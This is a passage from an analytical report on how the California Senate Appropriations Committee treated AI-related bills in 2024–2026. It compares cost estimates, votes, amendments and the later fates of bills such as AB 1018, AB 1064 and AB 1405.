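A bill that only requires a study is difficult to make cheaper. In 2024 the committee could remove the state registry from SB 942 and still have a bill that required companies to label AI-generated content. Removing the study from SB 366 would have left nothing in the bill. This may put study bills at a disadvantage even when they are inexpensive.

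But the committee has not treated all AI bills this way. In 2024 it passed SB 1288, which set up a working group on AI in schools, and SB 893, which proposed a research hub. In 2025 it passed SB 833, which required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to establish human oversight of the AI they used. This requirement resembled the rules on automated decision systems that Dodd had dropped from SB 896 a year before, but it applied to far fewer agencies.

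SB 53 is the most striking exception. Wiener's bill would then have created a consortium to develop a framework for CalCompute, a computing cluster. Planning a cluster creates pressure to fund its construction and operation later, and the committee's rules count such cost pressures against a bill. The committee still amended SB 53 and passed it 6–0, on the same day that it held proposals for a study and a working group. The bill became law in September 2025, after Wiener added safety and transparency duties for developers of the most powerful models.

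### SB 11 and SB 970

The committee amended Ashby's SB 11 and passed it 6–0. The bill addressed the same subject as SB 970, which the committee had held in May 2024 without trying to save it with amendments. The committee may have treated SB 11 differently because the bill was easier to change, or because members were more willing to change it.

The committee's membership had changed considerably. Ashby, Becker and Jones were members in May 2024, but none of them appears in the roll call for SB 7 a year later. Senators Christopher Cabaldon, Tim Grayson and Laura Richardson, all Democrats, were among the members who voted in 2025. A different group of senators may have liked the idea better.

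Committee membership does not explain the 2025 results either. Ashby and Becker had both left the committee, but it approved Ashby's SB 11 and not Becker's SB 468.

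## How did the committee treat AI bills from the Assembly?

The Senate Appropriations Committee decides on Assembly bills in August, about two weeks before the legislative year ends, so a bill's author who disagrees with the result has little time to respond.

### August 2024

On 15 August 2024 the committee passed two bills that would have set general rules for companies that develop or use AI and held a third, according to its summary sheet.

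| Bill | Author | Purpose | Decision | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 | Bauer-Kahan | Assessments of automated decision systems | Do pass as amended | Withdrawn by its author |
| AB 3211 | Wicks | Marking of AI-generated content | Do pass | Did not become law |
| AB 2877 | Bauer-Kahan | Consent before developers train AI on children's personal information | Held in committee | Ended there |

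Three bills are too few to estimate a hold rate. The committee also passed five other AI bills that day, all of which became law: AB 1836 and AB 2602 on digital replicas of performers, AB 2655 and AB 2839 on deceptive election content, and AB 3030 on AI-written messages to patients.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a San Ramon Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 2877. The bill would have barred developers from training AI on the personal information of anyone under 16 without consent. For children under 13, a parent would have had to give that consent. She put a related rule into AB 1064 in 2025.

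AB 3211, by Buffy Wicks, would have required marks in AI-generated content, labels on large online platforms and a way for cameras to record where an image came from. The bill never received a final Senate vote, but Wicks proposed requirements for platforms and camera makers again in AB 853.

AB 2013, by Jacqui Irwin, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It became law in September 2024 but does not appear on the suspense list. The chair probably sent it straight to the floor under Senate Rule 28.8, the route for bills without significant cost. Developers post the summaries on their own websites and no state agency has to collect them, so the bill could cost the state very little even if it required substantial work from companies.

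### August 2025

On 29 August 2025, the committee decided eight AI bills and held two of them, according to its results.

| Bill | Author | Purpose | Decision | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Krell | No defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously | Do pass, 7–0 | Became law |
| AB 489 | Bonta | No AI posing as a licensed health professional | Do pass, 7–0 | Became law |
| AB 853 | Wicks | Wider duties under the AI transparency law | Do pass, 5–2 | Became law |
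| AB 1018 | Bauer-Kahan | Tests, notices and appeals for automated decisions | Do pass, 5–2 | No final Senate vote |
| AB 979 | Irwin | State guidance on AI and cybersecurity | Do pass as amended, 7–0 | Became law |
| AB 1064 | Bauer-Kahan | Limits on chatbots for children | Do pass as amended, 5–2 | Vetoed |
| AB 410 | Wilson | Disclosure by bots that they are bots | Held in committee | Went no further in 2025 |
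| AB 1405 | Bauer-Kahan | Enrolment of AI auditors with the state | Held in committee | Became law in 2026 |

The committee held two of the eight AI bills from the Assembly, or 25%, close to the 27.5% for all bills that day. If five bills on related subjects are included, it held three of 13, or 23%. Of those five, the committee held AB 222, on energy use by data centres, and passed AB 325 on pricing algorithms, AB 446 on surveillance pricing, AB 621 on deepfake pornography and AB 1331 on workplace surveillance.

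The three bills that passed 7–0 required little of the state or of most companies. AB 316 changed what a defendant may argue in court, and AB 489 extended existing rules on professional titles to AI. AB 979 directed the state's cybersecurity centre to write a "playbook" for sharing information about threats with the AI industry. Like the proposals for an AI study and a working group that the committee had held in May, it required the state to produce a document, but an existing office would write it.

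### What AB 1018 would have cost

AB 1018 had by far the highest estimated cost of the eight, and the committee passed it without amendments. It covered automated systems used in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, education and health care. Developers would have had to assess how well their systems worked and whether they disadvantaged particular groups. Anyone who used a system for such a decision would have had to notify the person affected before and after the decision, and let them correct the data and appeal. The bill would also have required independent audits and set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

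These duties applied to government as well as business, and most of the estimated cost came from applying them to government. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) reproduces the committee staff's figures.

| Who would pay | Estimated cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies in total | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Notices, corrections, appeals and audits |
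| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year | Reviewing tools for hiring, permits and case management, then running appeals |
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions a year | Effects of losing tools such as pretrial risk assessments |
| University of California health systems | $42 million once, plus about $24 million a year | Audits, training and changes to systems |
| Health and Human Services Agency | Low millions to low tens of millions a year | Oversight and appeals in 12 departments |
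| State Water Board | Likely millions a year | Evaluations, audits, notices and appeals |
| Labor Commissioner | Possibly millions a year | Enforcement |
| Department of Justice | $2.5 million or less | Nine posts and outside experts for enforcement |
| Civil Rights Department | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year | Eight posts and an expert contract |
| State Controller's Office | About $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 a year | Information security staff |

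The rows overlap, since the total for state agencies presumably includes several of the agencies listed below it. Staff also expected new lawsuits to cost the trial courts an unknown amount.

The agencies based their cost estimates on different assumptions about what the bill covered. The Water Board thought the definition might include Excel workbooks. The Controller's Office estimated the cost of the staff it would need if it adopted a covered system. The Department of Corrections said it used no automated decision systems and expected no immediate cost, but it listed several risk assessment tools that would be expensive to bring into compliance if the bill applied to them. The Department of Finance thought the bill might cover its trial of generative AI to help analyse bills.

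The courts' estimate of "hundreds of millions" is the hardest to interpret because it is a very large figure based on a guess about how developers would react, not on the cost of specific tasks. The Judicial Council expected that universities, nonprofits and other developers of pretrial tools would not bother to comply, so judges might lose those tools altogether, which could be a serious problem.

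Some of these bodies also had a stake in the outcome. The list of the bill's opponents includes the University of California, the Judicial Council and Los Angeles County. The Judicial Council of California's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), a letter to Caballero ten days before the suspense decision, opposed the bill unless the author amended it. Staff mostly reported what each body told them. An opponent's estimate can still be right, and a body that expects high costs has a good reason to oppose a bill.

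Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that the estimates surprised her, given earlier reporting that state agencies made little use of such systems. Nearly 200 agencies had told the Department of Technology that they had no high-risk automated systems. If so, compliance should have cost them very little. But CalMatters found that state agencies were using or had used such systems, so the reported count was probably too low. It is unclear by how much the fiscal analysis overestimated the costs.

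### Why the committee could pass it anyway

The committee's rules don't limit how much a bill passed from the suspense file can cost. All five Democrats voted for AB 1018, and the two Republicans, Seyarto and Dahle, voted against it. Two of the five, Caballero and Aisha Wahab, had already voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee in July.

Passing the bill also did not commit the state to the whole sum. AB 1018 contained no appropriation, and the Department of Justice said its enforcement would depend on the Legislature providing money later. This argument is weaker for compliance costs, since an agency using a covered system would have had to follow the law even without more money.

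Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, could also still reduce its cost on the Senate floor. She had told CalMatters that she had no amendments planned but wanted to bring costs down where that made sense. On 5 September, a week after the committee's vote, the Senate exempted generative AI systems, added other exemptions and shortened how long companies had to keep records. Exempting generative AI should have lowered the estimate for the Health and Human Services Agency, which had cited the technology's spread through its software, and probably removed the Department of Finance's worry about its trial. The floor analysis still used the old figures.

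In a floor alert opposing the bill, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, told senators that it would cost nearly $80 million for the university's health systems, the Controller, the Department of Justice and the Civil Rights Department alone. Adding every figure in the analysis for those four gives about $76 million, but that sum mixes one-off costs with yearly ones and counts the Controller's Office three times, once for each period. The continuing cost for the four would be at most about $29 million a year. The estimate had not stopped the bill in committee, but it let opponents argue about cost again on the floor.

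### From AB 2930 to AB 1018

AB 1018 grew out of AB 2930 and earlier bills by Bauer-Kahan. Big technology companies and nearly 100 others, including Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble, opposed AB 2930. Bauer-Kahan withdrew it after amendments limited it to employment. AB 1018 restored the wider scope the following year. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported AB 1018, compared it to Colorado's AI Act.

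AB 1018 also did not reach a final vote. On 13 September 2025 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Wiener's request, according to FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking service. Wiener had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee and was probably acting for Bauer-Kahan, because Assembly members rely on a senator to manage their bills on the Senate floor.

The Senate took the bill up again on 21 August 2026. The Orange County Business Council described the new text as substantially narrower in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). Senators amended it once more on 28 August and made it ready for a final vote two days later. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) lists no action after that, and the session ended on 31 August, so the bill almost certainly died without a vote.

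The Appropriations Committee twice let the proposal through, and both times it failed on the Senate floor. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 947 was McNerney's successor to SB 7, on automated decisions about workers.

### AB 1064 and the unchanged estimate

The July version of AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, barred companies from offering children certain AI products. These included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, create a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour, and systems that gave children a "social score". The Attorney General could seek $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue.

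| | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | About $500,000 or less | About $500,000 or less |
| Staff and experts | One deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $100,000 for consultants | The same |
| Trial courts | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown, potentially significant |

The first column comes from the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis for 18 August, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and the second from the committee's addendum for 29 August. Staff revised the information to reflect the amendments, according to the addendum, but the fiscal estimate is the same.

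The amendments to AB 1064 changed which products the bill covered, but the department still wanted one lawyer to enforce it. They redefined a companion chatbot as one that, among other things, keeps up a persona offering companionship or claiming to provide therapy. They also clarified that the bill's rule on therapy applied where no mental health professional was directing the therapy. Staff listed the changes as the author's, and their purpose was evidently to settle what the bill meant. Amendments at a suspense hearing therefore do not necessarily reduce a bill's estimated cost. The estimate in the addendum to SB 942 a year earlier did change, because the committee had removed a state registry.

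The Senate narrowed the bill much further on 5 September. According to the floor analysis, *AB 1064* (2025), senators removed the limits on training AI with children's information, removed the whistleblower protections, and confined the ban to companion chatbots. Newsom vetoed the bill in October, warning that it could lead to a total ban on minors using such tools. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119. WilmerHale reports that it requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children sue if a violation harms them.

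AB 853 would have cost the Department of Justice about twice as much to enforce, up to $1 million a year, because the department wanted two lawyers and an analyst. The bill extended SB 942 from the makers of AI systems to large online platforms and the makers of cameras and phones, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025). SB 1000 of 2026 proposed to drop the law's threshold of one million users and its requirement to offer a visible label, at no significant cost to the Department of Justice, according to the committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

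### The two bills the committee held

AB 1405 would have required the Government Operations Agency to enrol AI auditors and take reports of misconduct from the public. The agency expected this to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That is at least ten times the Department of Justice's estimate for AB 1064, though far below the highest figures for AB 1018. Part of the money would have come from an AI Auditors Enrollment Fund. The fund's name suggests that auditors would have paid fees into it, but the committee's rules disregard offsetting revenue.

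AB 410 required bots using AI to disclose that they were bots. The committee placed it on the suspense file by a vote of 7–0 (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 18, 2025*, 2025), so its expected cost must have reached one of the suspense thresholds, but the exact amount is unclear. The cost was probably closer to that of AB 1064, which passed, because AB 410 set up no programme comparable to the enrolment of auditors.

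LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* said that legislators had delayed AB 1405, the auditor bill, to the next year. The committee's results list it, like AB 410 and every other held bill, as "Held in Committee and under submission". As with SB 813 in May, both descriptions can be right, since a bill held in 2025 could return in 2026.

AB 1405 did return, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 together with SB 813, McNerney's bill on private bodies that certify AI models. The final version of AB 1405 gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the bill covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international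 standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.
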